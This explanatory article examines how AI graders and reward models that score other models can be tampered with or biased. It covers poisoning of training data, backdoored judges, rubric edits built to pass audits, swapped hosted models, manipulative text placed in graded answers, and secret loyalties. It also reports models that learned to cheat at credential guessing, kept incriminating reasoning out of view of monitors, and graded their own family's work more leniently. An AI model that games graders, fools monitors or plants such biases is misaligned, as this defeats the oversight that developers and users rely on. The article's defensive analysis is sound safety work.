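# Trusting AI graders that may be tampered with: threats, audits and the use of several model families

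## What AI graders do in training and in safety tests

An AI grader is an AI model that scores or judges another model's output. Developers use graders in training, where the scores guide how the model changes, and in safety testing, where the verdicts help developers decide whether the model is fit for release. People once did most of this work and still do some, but they are slow and expensive. *Inducing Reward-Free Judging Rubrics that Reduce Over-Crediting in Agent Evaluation* (2026) describes grading by a strong language model as "the default scalable alternative to human evaluation".

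A grader is also a trained model, and the people who rely on it have usually seen little of its training. Its scores may be biased toward some kinds of answer because of an accident in its training data or because somebody altered it on purpose. In either case, the biased scores affect the model being trained or the published result of a test.

### One answer and its score

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) describes how the company tested its Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which are one model with two levels of safeguards. One test prompt asked for an injection dose of an illegal substance. The model declined to name the dose but explained in some detail how to make an injection safer. Anthropic chose to grade strictly and flagged many answers of this type for their procedural detail, even when they discouraged drug use. Without a system prompt (the standing instructions that a model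 receives before a conversation starts), the model responded harmlessly to 94.67% of harmful requests, compared with 96.34% for the previous release, Claude Opus 5. Answers about illegal substances made up most of the gap, so a more lenient grading rule could have narrowed it without any change in the model.

When a language model does the grading, it receives the request, the answer and usually a rubric (a written list of criteria), and returns a score, such as 4 out of 10.

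In training, the grader's score is used as a reward. The training algorithm adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, to make high-reward answers more likely and low-reward answers less likely. The model being trained, called the student, learns whatever behaviour actually earns high scores. Anthropic found that some computer-use exercises in Mythos 5.1's training had mistakenly rewarded guessing credentials, and that related cheating then appeared in exercises outside the training set.

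A safety test does not change the evaluated model's weights. A score of 4 falls below the pass mark, so the answer counts as a failure and is included in a percentage that people consult when deciding whether to release the model.

AI graders can be used in both training and safety tests. OpenAI's *Graders*, part of the documentation for a service that lets customers train its models further, lists what a call to a grader returns: a number in a field named "reward" and flags for errors, such as a refusal by the grading model. Not every grader is an AI; OpenAI also offers string comparison and small Python programs. For its published safety results, OpenAI uses what it calls an autograder to check that each answer is not unsafe and does not refuse a request the model should have met.

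### How a verdict becomes a number

Graders work pointwise or pairwise. A pointwise grader scores one response on its own, often criterion by criterion against a rubric. A pairwise grader receives two responses to the same prompt and picks the better one. It doesn't have to decide what each score on a scale means, but its verdict doesn't show whether either response is good.

There is also a difference in how people build graders. A judge is a language model that somebody has prompted to score or compare outputs, and it can usually write out its reasons. A reward model has gone through extra training on preference data, meaning records of which of two responses somebody preferred, and it typically outputs a bare number for each response. To get from preferences to numbers, developers commonly use the Bradley–Terry formula, which statisticians devised in the 1950s for ranking things by paired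 comparison:

P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(r_A − r_B), where sigmoid(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

r_A and r_B are the reward model's scores for the two responses. The formula gives a 50% chance that A is preferred if the scores are equal, 73% if A's score is higher by 1, and 95% if it is higher by 3. Training adjusts the reward model to make the recorded preferences as probable as possible.

The formula uses only the difference between two rewards, so a reward of 5 has no meaning by itself and any pass mark on that scale needs separate justification. The reward model learns the habits of whoever supplied the preferences, as well as their good judgement. If labellers pick the longer of two equally good answers 73% of the time, the best fit to their choices gives the longer answer one extra point.

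Those labellers were originally people. In *Constitutional AI* (2022), Yuntao Bai and colleagues at Anthropic had a language model choose between pairs of answers using a short list of written principles, and trained on its choices instead of human labels for harmlessness. This began reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), in which an AI grader supplies the rewards or preference labels.

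The last step runs from scores to weights. A widely used method is GRPO (group relative policy optimization), which researchers at the Chinese developer DeepSeek introduced in 2024. The student writes several responses to one prompt, the grader scores each, and the algorithm works out how far each score stands above or below the rest of the group:

A_i = (r_i − group mean) / group standard deviation

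A_i is the advantage of response i. Training makes responses with a positive advantage more likely and responses with a negative one less likely. The table gives an example with four responses, first with an honest grader and then with one that adds 4 points to response C for a feature unrelated to quality.

| Response | Honest score | Advantage | Score with the lean | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
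| A | 9 | +1.34 | 9 | +0.82 |
| B | 7 | +0.45 | 7 | 0.00 |
| C | 5 | −0.45 | 9 | +0.82 |
| D | 3 | −1.34 | 3 | −1.63 |

The student now learns to repeat response C instead of avoiding it. Response B no longer has any advantage, although its score did not change.

Suppose instead that the grader takes 2 points off every score. The group mean also drops by 2, so the advantages stay the same and training is unaffected. But in a safety test with a pass mark of 6, only one of the four responses passes, when two would pass with honest scores. A grader can therefore be safe to train on but misleading in a test. The reverse can also happen, because the formula divides by the spread of the group's scores. If four responses all deserve a 7 and the grader gives one of them 7.1, that response gets an advantage of +1.73, although the extra 0.1 would barely change a test average.

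### Where developers use AI graders now

Developers' reports are most concrete about testing. OpenAI used an autograder's not-unsafe verdicts to estimate that 99.9534% of GPT-5.4 Thinking's outputs would comply with its harassment policy, which leaves 466 violations per million. If the autograder missed half of all violations, the true number would be 932 per million, and the compliance rate would still be above 99.9%.

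The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes how OpenAI used several models to estimate how often the new model would overstep its authority as a coding agent inside the company. OpenAI replayed 54,218 past tasks with GPT-6 Astra and with its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, while a language model simulated the responses of the software tools. To test realism, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to tell the replayed sessions from the originals, and it mistook the replay for the original 42.6% of the time. A monitoring model then rated each session for misaligned behaviour on a scale from 0 to 4. Astra received 34 flags at level 3 or above and Sol received 73, which OpenAI reports as a drop of about 53% in serious flags.

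The difference between Astra and Sol is only 39 verdicts out of more than 54,000, and it is shaky even if nobody tampered with the monitor. The monitor's ratings depend on the model's chain of thought, the reasoning text it writes before answering, and OpenAI found that Astra is less likely than Sol to put incriminating information there. Some of the improvement could therefore be due to the monitor detecting less. OpenAI treats the comparison as one signal among several, and Astra also did better than Sol on other tests.

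Anthropic grades long test conversations against a separate rubric for each area of risk, so it warns against comparing scores across areas. It also used what it calls an LLM policy grader to identify coding sessions that were purely defensive security work, then measured how often its safeguards blocked them. Its broadest alignment test relies on graders even more. According to *Automated Behavioral Audit*, a third-party summary of the method, one model plays the investigator in 2,300 sessions and a separate judge scores the evaluated model on roughly 30 dimensions of behaviour. This produces about 69,000 scores for each model, far more than a review team could check by hand.

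Judges now also score evidence about a model's internal states. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) discusses a test of Claude Mythos 5.2 in which an investigator with tools for reading the model's internals reviews each transcript and a judge rates the result for evaluation awareness from 1 to 10. The judge gave 43% of transcripts a score of 6 or more, which is supposed to mean that the model treated the situation as a test and acted on that. cheema objects that readers still cannot tell how common the behaviour is or what difference it makes.

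The companies disclose less about graders in training. OpenAI lists its "grading during reinforcement learning" among the things it improved for Astra's alignment, but doesn't describe the graders there. Academic papers give more detail. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) describes a grader trained on the scores of other graders. Several frontier models scored each sample response against a rubric, and a smaller model learned to reproduce their median score. *Eat Your Precision* (2026) studies training on rubrics, with medical questions among the data. Its researchers chose one grader for all their experiments from five candidates by comparing each candidate's judgments on 40 responses with reference judgments. They chose a model from Alibaba's Qwen family, which had the best average correlation, 0.714. This is a sensible way to find a competent grader, and more than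 many users do, but a test on 40 ordinary responses can reveal almost nothing about how a grader behaves on rare inputs.

### What the user of a grader cannot see

Anthropic describes the training data of Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 as a proprietary mix of public web text, public and private datasets, and synthetic data from other models. A customer who uses either model as a judge will learn little more about the data than that. Downloadable weights only partly help, because a developer can publish the weights and keep the data private.

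Later fine-tuning and the system prompt are just as easy to hide, and either can change the verdicts completely. In *Where LLM Graders Succeed and Break*, Habibullah, Alshoibi and Alshiekh (2026) tested graders on a computer vision exam that 570 students had taken and two people had marked independently. The best AI configuration was off by 1.64 points out of 35 on average, while the two human markers differed from each other by 2.61. When the researchers put a short "strict grader" preamble before the task, 14 of 17 open-weights models went wrong by 8 points or more, and three of those stopped grading altogether. Fine-tuning on about 3,900 marked examples almost removed the sensitivity to harsh preambles in five small models. The study used student exams and involved no attack, but the result also applies to tampering, because a user who sends answers to a grading service sees neither the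 preamble nor the fine-tuning, and the model's name can stay the same through both.

OpenAI warns that its policies, graders and datasets change over time, so scores from older system cards are generally not comparable with new ones. Anthropic reports that, among other changes to one security test, it upgraded the grader for reward hacking (getting a high score without doing the task as intended) to "a newer model". Scores are even harder to compare across companies. In *EvalSafetyGap*, a survey of 373 studies, Ulurmak and Kurban (2026) found that organisations use different judges, protocols and attack budgets. They also caution that grading by models adds uncertainty unless it is anchored to human checks or task outcomes.

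### Error, bias and tampering

A grader that gives the same answer a 6 on Monday and a 7 on Tuesday is making random errors, which averaging many scores can reduce. If a single score is typically off by 2 points in either direction, and the errors are independent, then the average of 400 scores is off by about 0.1 and the average of 40,000 by about 0.01. Random errors also tend to cancel out over many training steps, because they don't push the model being trained in a consistent direction.

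Inherited bias is a systematic error that nobody planted. It comes from pretraining, later training or the preferences the grader learned from, and it pushes scores in the same direction every time. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) gives a constructed example in which someone building a tool that writes feedback for users tries a new prompt asking for plainer writing. The grader's scores rise with length (the correlation is 0.43) and plain writing is shorter, so the new prompt looks like a disappointment. Testing ten times as many items would only make the wrong conclusion look firmer. Outside information about the bias, such as a sample of human labels, would help.

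The developer of a test can sometimes estimate the bias and subtract it. OpenAI does this on HealthBench Professional, a medical test on which longer answers have more chances to satisfy the rubric. It deducts 1.47 points for every 500 characters beyond 2,000, which lowers GPT-5.5's score from 57.2 to 51.8. An uncorrected bias is more serious in training, because the student keeps moving toward what the grader favors. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) examines what happens when an optimizer works against a biased judge.

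A tampered grader is one whose data, weights, instructions or serving somebody deliberately altered to change its verdicts. As with accidental bias, grading more items does not average out the resulting bias, but here the attacker can choose where it appears. A grader with a backdoor behaves normally until an input contains a particular feature, called the trigger. If the trigger is present in one answer out of a thousand and adds 5 points, the average over all answers rises by 0.005, which nobody will notice, while the answers that the attacker cares about all pass.

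An accidental bias in a grader can produce the same verdicts as a deliberate attack. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 grades transcripts slightly more leniently when told that Claude wrote them. This bias is probably inherited, and Anthropic could report it because it had a test for it. If someone had planted the same leniency, the scores would have been the same, and a careful attacker would have tied it to a feature that no one had a test for.

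## Ways a grader can be tampered with

An attacker can change a grader's verdicts without working for the company that built it. A grader depends on web text, annotators' labels, model weights downloaded from strangers, written instructions and the servers it runs on, and a different group of people can tamper with each. The table covers each stage, from the grader's training data to the answer it is grading.

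| Point of entry | Who could do it | Access needed | Gain | Trace left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public data that the grader's developer later collects | Anyone who can publish online | None inside the company | Uncertain: a lean or backdoor in the base model, and perhaps in every grader built on it | The text itself, somewhere in an enormous dataset |
| Dishonest annotator | A paid or volunteer labeller | Some of the preference data | Higher scores for chosen answers | Labels that a second annotator would dispute |
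| Altered weights in a repository | Anyone who uploads a model or an add-on for one | Full control of the uploaded copy | Close control of the verdict whenever the trigger is present | A file that differs from the original, if there is an original |
| Insider at the developer | An employee, or an outsider with stolen credentials | Training data, code or finished weights | The same control, in a grader that customers already trust | Access logs and version history, unless the insider can edit them |
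| Changed rubric or system prompt | Whoever writes or deploys the instructions | Permission to edit a text file | A lean in a chosen subject area | A readable edit that can pass for routine improvement |
| Provider that serves another model | The company that runs the service | Control of the servers | Lower costs, or verdicts of its choosing | Little in any one verdict; statistical differences over many |
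| Text in the graded output | The developer of the evaluated model, or the model itself | Influence over the answer | A higher score for that answer | The text, if somebody keeps the transcript |

*AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026), a report on protecting AI systems from secret modification, ranks nation-states as the most likely attackers. It leaves financially motivated groups off its main list because tampering with a model earns little compared with ransomware or stealing the weights. Graders are probably an exception. A pass on a safety test or a high place on a leaderboard is worth money to the developer of the evaluated model, and a provider that swaps in a cheaper grader saves a little on every request.

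### Public data

Poisoning public data is the easiest attack to attempt, but it gives the attacker the least control over the result. The attacker publishes text and hopes that a developer will collect it, that it will pass the filters and that it will have the intended effect. Banerjee and Aarne call this "spray and pray".

An attacker can plant a backdoor in a language model with a few hundred malicious documents, even if they make up a tiny share of its training data. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, and mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training data. The backdoor made a model produce gibberish whenever its trigger appeared. The attack failed with 100 documents but worked with 250 at every model size, although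 the largest models trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For a 13-billion-parameter model, 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training data.

Fine-tuning showed the same pattern. The researchers trained Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to comply with harmful requests when a trigger was present. The attack needed about the same number of poisoned examples whether the training data had 1,000 clean examples or 100,000.

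A developer therefore can't rely on a large training set or a large model to protect a grader from poisoned text. Many graders could also be built on the same poisoned base model. But the result does not show that 250 documents can produce a grader that favors somebody. Gibberish is a simple behavior to teach, and it is easy to notice in a grader because nonsense in place of a score causes an error. Souly and colleagues didn't test graders, or whether their backdoors survive the later training that turns a base model into an assistant or a judge. In a related experiment, further training on clean text slowly weakened a backdoor. They leave open whether more complicated behavior takes more poisoned data.

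There is some evidence that a backdoor takes more training data when its trigger depends on the meaning of the text. Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, used fewer than 900 training samples to give a 7-billion-parameter model a backdoor with a fixed trigger and response. They then trained the same kind of model to favor a particular politician, but only in conversations where the user already held suitable extreme views. That took about 60,000 training conversations, and the behavior still appeared in only about 70% of the conversations where it should have. An attacker may therefore need far more than 250 documents to give a grader a bias that depends on understanding the answer.

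Developers can search their data for poison, but examining examples in isolation may mislead them. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Homeopathic Learning*, found sets of poisoned examples that failed to create a backdoor alone but reliably created one when mixed with clean examples of the same task. A reviewer who trained a small model on only the suspicious examples and found no backdoor would wrongly conclude that they were harmless.

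### Annotators

A dishonest annotator can tamper with a reward model more directly, because the model learns from the labels themselves. *GREAT* (2025), a paper on backdoors in preference training, describes earlier attacks that succeeded with 1–5% of the data poisoned. *SAFER* (2025) cites one that succeeded with 0.5%, but in that case the poisoned preferences trained the final model directly, without a separate reward model. An annotator who labelled a few percent of the data could poison that much alone.

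Most companies keep their preference data private, which limits this attack to people they have hired or given access. But Banerjee and Aarne point out that the public has similar access if a developer trains on its users' thumbs-up ratings.

### BadJudge

Tong, Wang and colleagues (2025) report the main experiment on graders themselves in *BADJUDGE*. They fine-tuned Mistral-7B-Instruct, a small open model, to score answers from 1 to 5, and poisoned 10% of its training examples so that it would reward answers containing a trigger. Their imagined attacker also controls the evaluated model and trains it to put the trigger in every answer. They measured the effect on answers to 80 test prompts.

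The researchers repeated the attack at three levels of access. At the weakest, which represents public data, the attacker can choose the text of the poisoned examples but not their scores. At the middle level, which represents a dishonest annotator, the attacker can choose the scores too. At the strongest, which represents altered weights, the attacker also decides which examples to poison. The table gives the average score of the attacker's model for three kinds of trigger, before and after the researchers poisoned the grader.

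| Access | First kind | Second kind | Third kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weakest (public data) | 1.31 → 2.33 | 1.55 → 1.24 | 1.39 → 1.34 |
| Middle (annotator) | 1.35 → 2.96 | 2.38 → 4.62 | 1.38 → 1.70 |
| Strongest (weights) | 1.51 → 4.90 | 1.77 → 4.00 | 1.77 → 4.71 |

When the attacker has the strongest access, the poisoned grader gives the attacker's answers an average of 4.90, almost a perfect score. GPT-4o-mini, an OpenAI model used as an outside reference, rated the same answers at about 1.6. Graders built on Qwen and Llama models were not much harder to poison. They gave the top score to 90% and 79% of the attacker's answers, compared with 94% for the Mistral grader.

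The evidence for the weakest level is much thinner. The paper's abstract reports a 20% score inflation at this level, which matches the rise from 1.31 to 2.33 if it is measured as a share of the five-point scale. The other two kinds of trigger produced no rise, and even with the one that worked, only 1.25% of answers received a 5. The setup also favored the attacker, because the researchers directly poisoned a tenth of the grader's fine-tuning data instead of posting pages on the web. A stranger posting pages could hope to poison only a far smaller share.

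Some of the other headline numbers are also reported inconsistently. According to the abstract, poisoned toxicity judges, which screen prompts for harmful content, passed toxic prompts 89% of the time. The results table gives 82.9%, and the judge already passed 45.0% before the poisoning, so the attack added about 38 percentage points. In the main text, poisoning only 1% of a grader's data raised its scores for the attacker from 1.4 to 4.6, while the appendix lists a rise from 2.03 to 4.54 for what should be the same experiment. Either increase would be a serious problem for anyone relying on the grader.

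The toxicity judge's accuracy on ordinary prompts stayed at 92.7%, so a normal accuracy test would not have revealed the tampering. The Mistral grader that gave the attacker 4.90 agreed with GPT-4o-mini on clean answers slightly more often than before (45.0%, up from 42.5%). With the third kind of trigger, though, agreement fell to 25.0%.

Pairwise grading was harder to attack and easier to check. Only the first kind of trigger worked well, and only when the attacker had the strongest access. In that case, the attacker's win rate rose from 22.5% to 95.0%, but the grader's agreement with GPT-4o-mini on clean comparisons fell from 78.75% to 53.8%, barely better than chance, so even a small check would have led a user to reject the grader.

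Tong and colleagues also tried three methods of spotting triggered answers as they arrive. The most sensitive method flagged 79% to 94% of them, depending on the kind of trigger, but it also flagged over 80% of clean answers.

### Averaging the weights of two graders

The defence that Tong and colleagues propose is weight merging. They take two graders with the same base model, one trained for pointwise and one for pairwise grading, and average every weight:

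θ_merged = ½ θ_A + ½ θ_B

θ_A and θ_B are the full lists of weights of the two graders. To see why this could help, write each grader as the shared base model θ_0 plus whatever its own fine-tuning changed, so that θ_A = θ_0 + δ_A and θ_B = θ_0 + δ_B. Then

θ_merged = θ_0 + ½ δ_A + ½ δ_B

Merging two graders by averaging their weights halves the changes specific to each one, including any backdoor. A model's behavior doesn't change in proportion to its weights, so halving these changes can be enough to stop a backdoor from working. Developers already merge graders this way to get one model that can do both kinds of grading, so the defence adds little work.

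For pointwise grading with the strongest access, merging the two graders cut the attacker's average score from 4.90 to 1.62, and no answer received the top score. This is a little surprising because both merged graders had a backdoor, and the paper's explanation, that a clean model dilutes a compromised one, fits best when only one does. With the middle level of access, the average fell from 2.96 to 1.60.

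With the weakest access, however, merging had almost no effect on the average, which went from 2.33 to 2.38. In pairwise grading, merging reduced the attacker's win rate from 95.0% to 58.8% with the strongest access, still more than twice the original rate before tampering. With the weakest access, the win rate rose from 31.2% to 46.2%.

The algebra also shows that merging keeps anything already in θ_0 at full strength, so we should not expect it to remove a backdoor that entered the base model through public data. Merging also requires the weights of two graders that share a base model. A customer who reaches a grader through a provider's service doesn't have those weights, and nobody can average a Qwen grader with a Llama grader in this way.

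The researchers compared merging with further fine-tuning on clean data, which reduced the 4.90 to 2.79. Fine-tuning gave a smaller improvement than merging, and it assumes the user has data known to be clean.

### Insiders

An insider can see how the company filters its data and design poisoned data to get past the filters. Banerjee and Aarne suspect that companies also vet their private fine-tuning data less carefully than web data, because they expect attacks to come from outside. Senior staff are especially hard to guard against, since they can often override security controls and explain away unusual access. Banerjee and Aarne also worry that an insider could leave the company's data alone, train a poisoned model separately and swap it for the real one. Checks on a model's provenance are meant to catch this attack.

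Bowers, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Poisoning Fine-tuning Datasets of Constitutional Classifiers*, tested how much data an insider would have to poison. Constitutional classifiers are Anthropic's filters against dangerous use of its models. The ones tested here judged users' requests instead of another model's answers, so they are not quite graders, but their task is almost the same as a safety judge's. About 32 poisoned examples were enough to make a classifier fail to flag harmful requests that contained the trigger, whether the training set had roughly 8,000, 16,500 or 33,000 examples. This extends the finding of Souly and colleagues to these classifiers.

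The researchers then repeated the attack on Claude Haiku 4.5 with a dataset resembling the one Anthropic uses internally. After training with 32 poisoned examples, the model let through 67 of 100 harmful requests, and with 128 it let through all of them, though each figure comes from a single training run.

Classifiers with a backdoor were often easier to fool with other manipulative requests too, and red-teamers, whose job is to attack a system before release, might notice that. But with some plausible mixtures of training data this side effect became small, and Bowers and colleagues conclude that an insider could probably get a poisoned classifier through testing. They used fixed sets of attacks, though, and human red-teamers might do better because they adapt as they go.

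### Attacks that leave the weights alone

Changing a grader's instructions takes much less skill than changing its weights. In the exam study by Habibullah and colleagues, a one-line preamble derailed most of the open-weights graders, but that crude change was easy to catch. *Rubrics as an Attack Surface* (Ding, Pang and colleagues, 2026) looked for rubric edits that nobody would catch.

Their attacker can edit the rubric and nothing else. The company tests each new rubric on a benchmark, where it compares the judge's choices with human preferences, and then uses the rubric on other material that it can't check so easily. Write Agr(R, D) for the judge's rate of agreement with a trusted reference when it applies rubric R to dataset D. The attacker wants an edited rubric R′ that satisfies two conditions:

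Agr(R′, benchmark) ≥ Agr(R, benchmark) − ε

Agr(R′, target) < Agr(R, target) − τ

Here ε is a small tolerance and τ is the amount of harm the attacker wants to exceed. In words, the new rubric passes the company's test but does worse on the material the attacker cares about.

With Qwen3-14B as the judge, rubric edits that kept the original criteria and read like ordinary refinements cut accuracy on the target material by up to 9.5% for helpfulness and 27.9% for harmlessness. The attacker needed a sample of the target material to find these edits. Adding worked examples to the prompt, combining several judges and testing on more than one benchmark all reduced the effect, but none eliminated it.

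A rubric is plain text, so comparing the old and new versions shows exactly which words changed, unlike with a change in weights. But teams revise their rubrics all the time for good reasons, so tampering may not stand out. According to *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of rubric-based grading, restoring the old rubric may also come too late if the company has already trained a model on the bad verdicts, because the drift remains in that model.

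The provider of a hosted grader can make a bigger change by swapping the model, without editing anything the customer sees. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) considers providers that advertise one model but serve another, deliberately or by accident. The substitute may be a smaller model from the same family, a model from a different family or a fine-tuned variant. *API-TAIL* (2026) focuses on partial substitution, where the provider sends only a fraction ρ of requests to a cheaper model. Most verdicts then still come from the advertised model, while the provider saves money on the rest.

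If the provider picks requests at random, as *API-TAIL* assumes, a small ρ may not matter much to somebody who only wants an average score. A substitute that scores 2 points too high and handles 5% of requests raises the average by 0.1. But a provider with a stake in the results could send one company's answers to a lenient grader and everybody else's to the advertised one. A customer who had carefully tested the advertised model would then have learned nothing about the verdicts on that company's answers.

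Finally, the graded answer can contain text that manipulates the grader, such as instructions disguised as part of the answer. *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Al Masoud, Anju and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 45 studies, treats this as one of the main threats to judges. The score is just as wrong as one from a tampered grader, even though this grader's weights and instructions are intact.

### Constant leans and secret loyalties

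The behavior an attacker plants in a grader matters as much as where they plant it. The simplest is a constant bias, such as one toward a political position or toward refusals. Banerjee and Aarne consider this the least worrying kind of subversion, because evaluators can expose the bias, whether or not anyone planted it, by asking about the same subject repeatedly.

A bias toward one beneficiary is harder to find and more useful to the attacker. If a reward model adds 1 point only to the answers of one company's model, that model will win 73% of comparisons with an equally good rival under the Bradley–Terry formula. The grader would look fair to an auditor who never tested it on that company's answers.

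Someone other than the author of the answers can benefit from tampering with a grader. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* (Kwon et al., 2026) gives a general definition, under which a model has a secret loyalty if somebody has intentionally caused it to advance a specific actor's interests and the people who use or audit the model don't know. The actor, called the principal, could be a government, a company or a single executive. A grader with a secret loyalty might mark down safety-test answers that criticize its principal, or reward a student model for small favors to the principal throughout training.

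*A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties*, a summary of that work, places loyalties along two dimensions. The first is how broad the conditions for activation are. At one end, the model acts only on a single secret password, and at the other, it looks for an opportunity in every conversation. The second is how freely the model chooses how to act. An ordinary backdoor is narrow on both. Most of what a grader can do is move a score up or down, so the first dimension matters more for graders. A loyal grader that could recognize its principal's interests in any answer would need no trigger, so no odd phrase would appear in the transcripts.

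Nobody in this literature has built such a grader. The closest examples are Lamerton and Roger's chatbots, which were based on three sizes of Qwen-2.5. They encouraged users to take extreme actions that would benefit one politician, but did so in at most 1 of 100 test conversations when a similar politician would benefit instead. Auditors who worked only from the chatbots' answers and did not know who the politician was failed to detect the loyalty. Lamerton and Roger describe these loyalties as narrow, and it is still unknown whether current methods can produce a broad one.

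### Cases outside research

The work described above documents tampered graders only in research experiments. This is only weak evidence that real cases are rare, because users of a grader with a well-hidden backdoor would have little reason to investigate.

Models other than graders have already been tampered with. In 2025 a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator placed malicious text in public code repositories, and DeepSeek trained its R1 model on it. According to Banerjee and Aarne, this gave users a way around the model's safety guardrails. One person did this from outside the company, so the threat in the first row of the table is more than theoretical, although bypassing a guardrail is a cruder goal than biasing a grader's verdicts.

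The other case resembles a loyalty. In July 2025, users found that Grok 4, from Elon Musk's company xAI, sometimes searched for Musk's opinions before answering politically sensitive questions. xAI said the behavior was unintended and arose because the model had information about who made it. If that is right, nobody tampered with the model, but a judge built on it could still have graded political answers by how well they matched Musk's views.

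## Biases that nobody planted

If xAI's account is right, the company did not intend Grok 4 to look up Musk's opinions. Graders pick up unintended biases too. A developer can collect honest preferences, train on them carefully and still ship a grader that favors certain values, writing styles or companies. A bias planted by an attacker can therefore be mistaken for an accidental one.

### Values from the base model

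A reward model usually starts out as an existing language model. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, found that two reward models trained on the same preference data often end up with different values.

Language models handle text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words drawn from a fixed vocabulary. The researchers asked a reward model a question, such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?", and had it score every token in its vocabulary as the answer. This ranks all the tokens from most to least rewarded. An earlier study by some of the same researchers tried the method on two reward models that one developer had trained on the same preferences. The one based on Google's Gemma scored versions of "Love" highest, and the one based on Llama preferred "Freedom".

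To find out whether this was a fluke, Christian and colleagues tested ten leading reward models on 54 versions of the question, half of which asked for the worst thing instead of the greatest. They used a word list from psychology that separates agency (individual achievement, as in "success" and "skills") from communion (relationships, as in "love" and "friends"). When the question was positive, Llama-based models ranked agency words higher than Gemma-based models did, and communion words lower. When it was negative, the pattern reversed. The differences were moderate, at 0.40 to 0.43 standard deviations. Among their ten highest-scoring tokens, Gemma-based models had an average of 5 communion words and no agency words, while Llama-based models had 3.67 communion words and 2.33 agency words.

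The same split was already present in the base models, before any reward training. One way to see it is to treat the difference between two language models as if it were a reward:

r(y) = log P_Llama(y) − log P_Gemma(y)

P_Llama(y) and P_Gemma(y) are the probabilities that the two models give to the answer y. Up to a constant and a scale factor, r is the reward that would turn Gemma into Llama if Gemma were trained on it. The researchers weighted each token by how likely the models were to use it, so that junk tokens wouldn't dominate. Out of about 85,000 tokens, "Freedom" ranked first and "Love" second to last, ahead of only a formatting mark. "Freedom" also scored higher than "Love" in all 21 pairings of larger and smaller Llama and Gemma models, and the gap generally grew with model size.

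The developers of the ten reward models may have used different preference data, so Christian and colleagues trained their own reward models on a small Llama and a small Gemma, with identical data and settings. With about 77,000 preferences, the gap between the two was widest at the start and stopped narrowing about a third of the way through training. In further runs with 13,000 to 106,000 preferences, more data narrowed the gap, and it took roughly 100,000 to bring the two models close together. A reward model based on Qwen still differed from both after 100,000. Other researchers had trained a Llama-based and a Gemma-based model on more than 630,000 preferences, and those two remained far apart, perhaps because their training method is designed to preserve the base model's language abilities.

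Graders don't usually score one-word answers to big questions. The study doesn't measure how often the bias changes the verdict between two full-length answers, which may almost never happen when one is clearly better. The retraining does show that the bias comes from outside the preference data. An auditor could read all 77,000 preferences and find nothing to explain why one reward model favors freedom and the other love.

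### Confidence, length and familiar style

Preference training can also introduce biases. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models, including the one that led a major leaderboard at the time. They mostly used questions with known answers, so they could tell when a model had rewarded something other than correctness.

All five reward models gave lower scores to answers that expressed uncertainty. When the researchers added an opening such as "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" to the correct answer, the models' accuracy at scoring it above a wrong answer fell by an average of 22.6%. Some penalty for hedging is reasonable, since a direct correct answer is more useful, but a hedged correct answer should still score above a wrong one. When both answers were wrong, the models scored the confident one higher, although the hedged one deserved the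 higher score.

The models also favored answers that agreed with the user. When a wrong suggestion was added to the user's message, on questions that a reward model could get right, the five models preferred the user's wrong answer between 24% and 63% of the time.

Some developers' attempts to remove a bias toward long answers appear to have created the opposite bias. Fein and colleagues took correct solutions to school math problems, about 171 words long on average, and had a language model pad them to about 477 words. The oldest of the five reward models, built on a small model called DeBERTa, rewarded the padding. Several newer ones, whose developers had curated the training data to remove the bias toward length, became more likely to prefer a short wrong answer to a long correct one.

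Finally, the researchers looked for bias toward the style of particular language models. For each of 4,800 responses, they calculated how probable the text was under one language model compared with nine others, and checked whether the reward rose or fell with that relative probability. The correlations were weak on average, around 0.1 in size, but each reward model had correlations of 0.2 to 0.4, positive or negative, with some language models. That corresponds to 4% to 16% of the variation in how the reward model ranked the responses. Some of this may reflect real differences in quality, because some language models write better than others and the analysis didn't control for the quality of the responses.

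Fein and colleagues reduced the biases about length and confidence by removing a single direction from the reward model's internal activations. This did not work for deference to the user, where it also removed useful agreement, and they expect that such a simple fix will not work for style either.

### The name on the answer

A grader can also respond to who supposedly wrote an answer, as Mythos 5.1 did with transcripts credited to Claude. In *Value Leakage*, Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026) ran a larger experiment on this, using coding agents as graders. They used Claude Code with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 and Codex with OpenAI's GPT-5.4.

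Each agent received a file with ten questions and four answers to each, and had to pick the best answer to each question. A column in the file named the model behind each answer: Claude Opus 3, Claude Haiku 3.5, GPT-4o or GPT-4o mini. Claude Haiku 4.5 had actually written all the answers, and the researchers shuffled the names at random, so an unbiased grader would pick each name 25% of the time. They ran each agent 250 times on everyday chat questions and 250 times on mathematical proofs, giving 2,500 verdicts per agent on each set.

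On the proofs, Claude Code picked the answer labeled Claude Opus 3 in 37% of cases, the one labeled GPT-4o in 26%, and one of the two labeled as smaller models in the remaining 37%. Codex showed no preference between Claude Opus 3 and GPT-4o on the proofs. On the chat questions, Codex preferred GPT-4o and Claude Code again preferred Claude Opus 3. A third agent, based on Qwen, favored answers labeled as Anthropic models, even though none of the labels named a model from its own developer.

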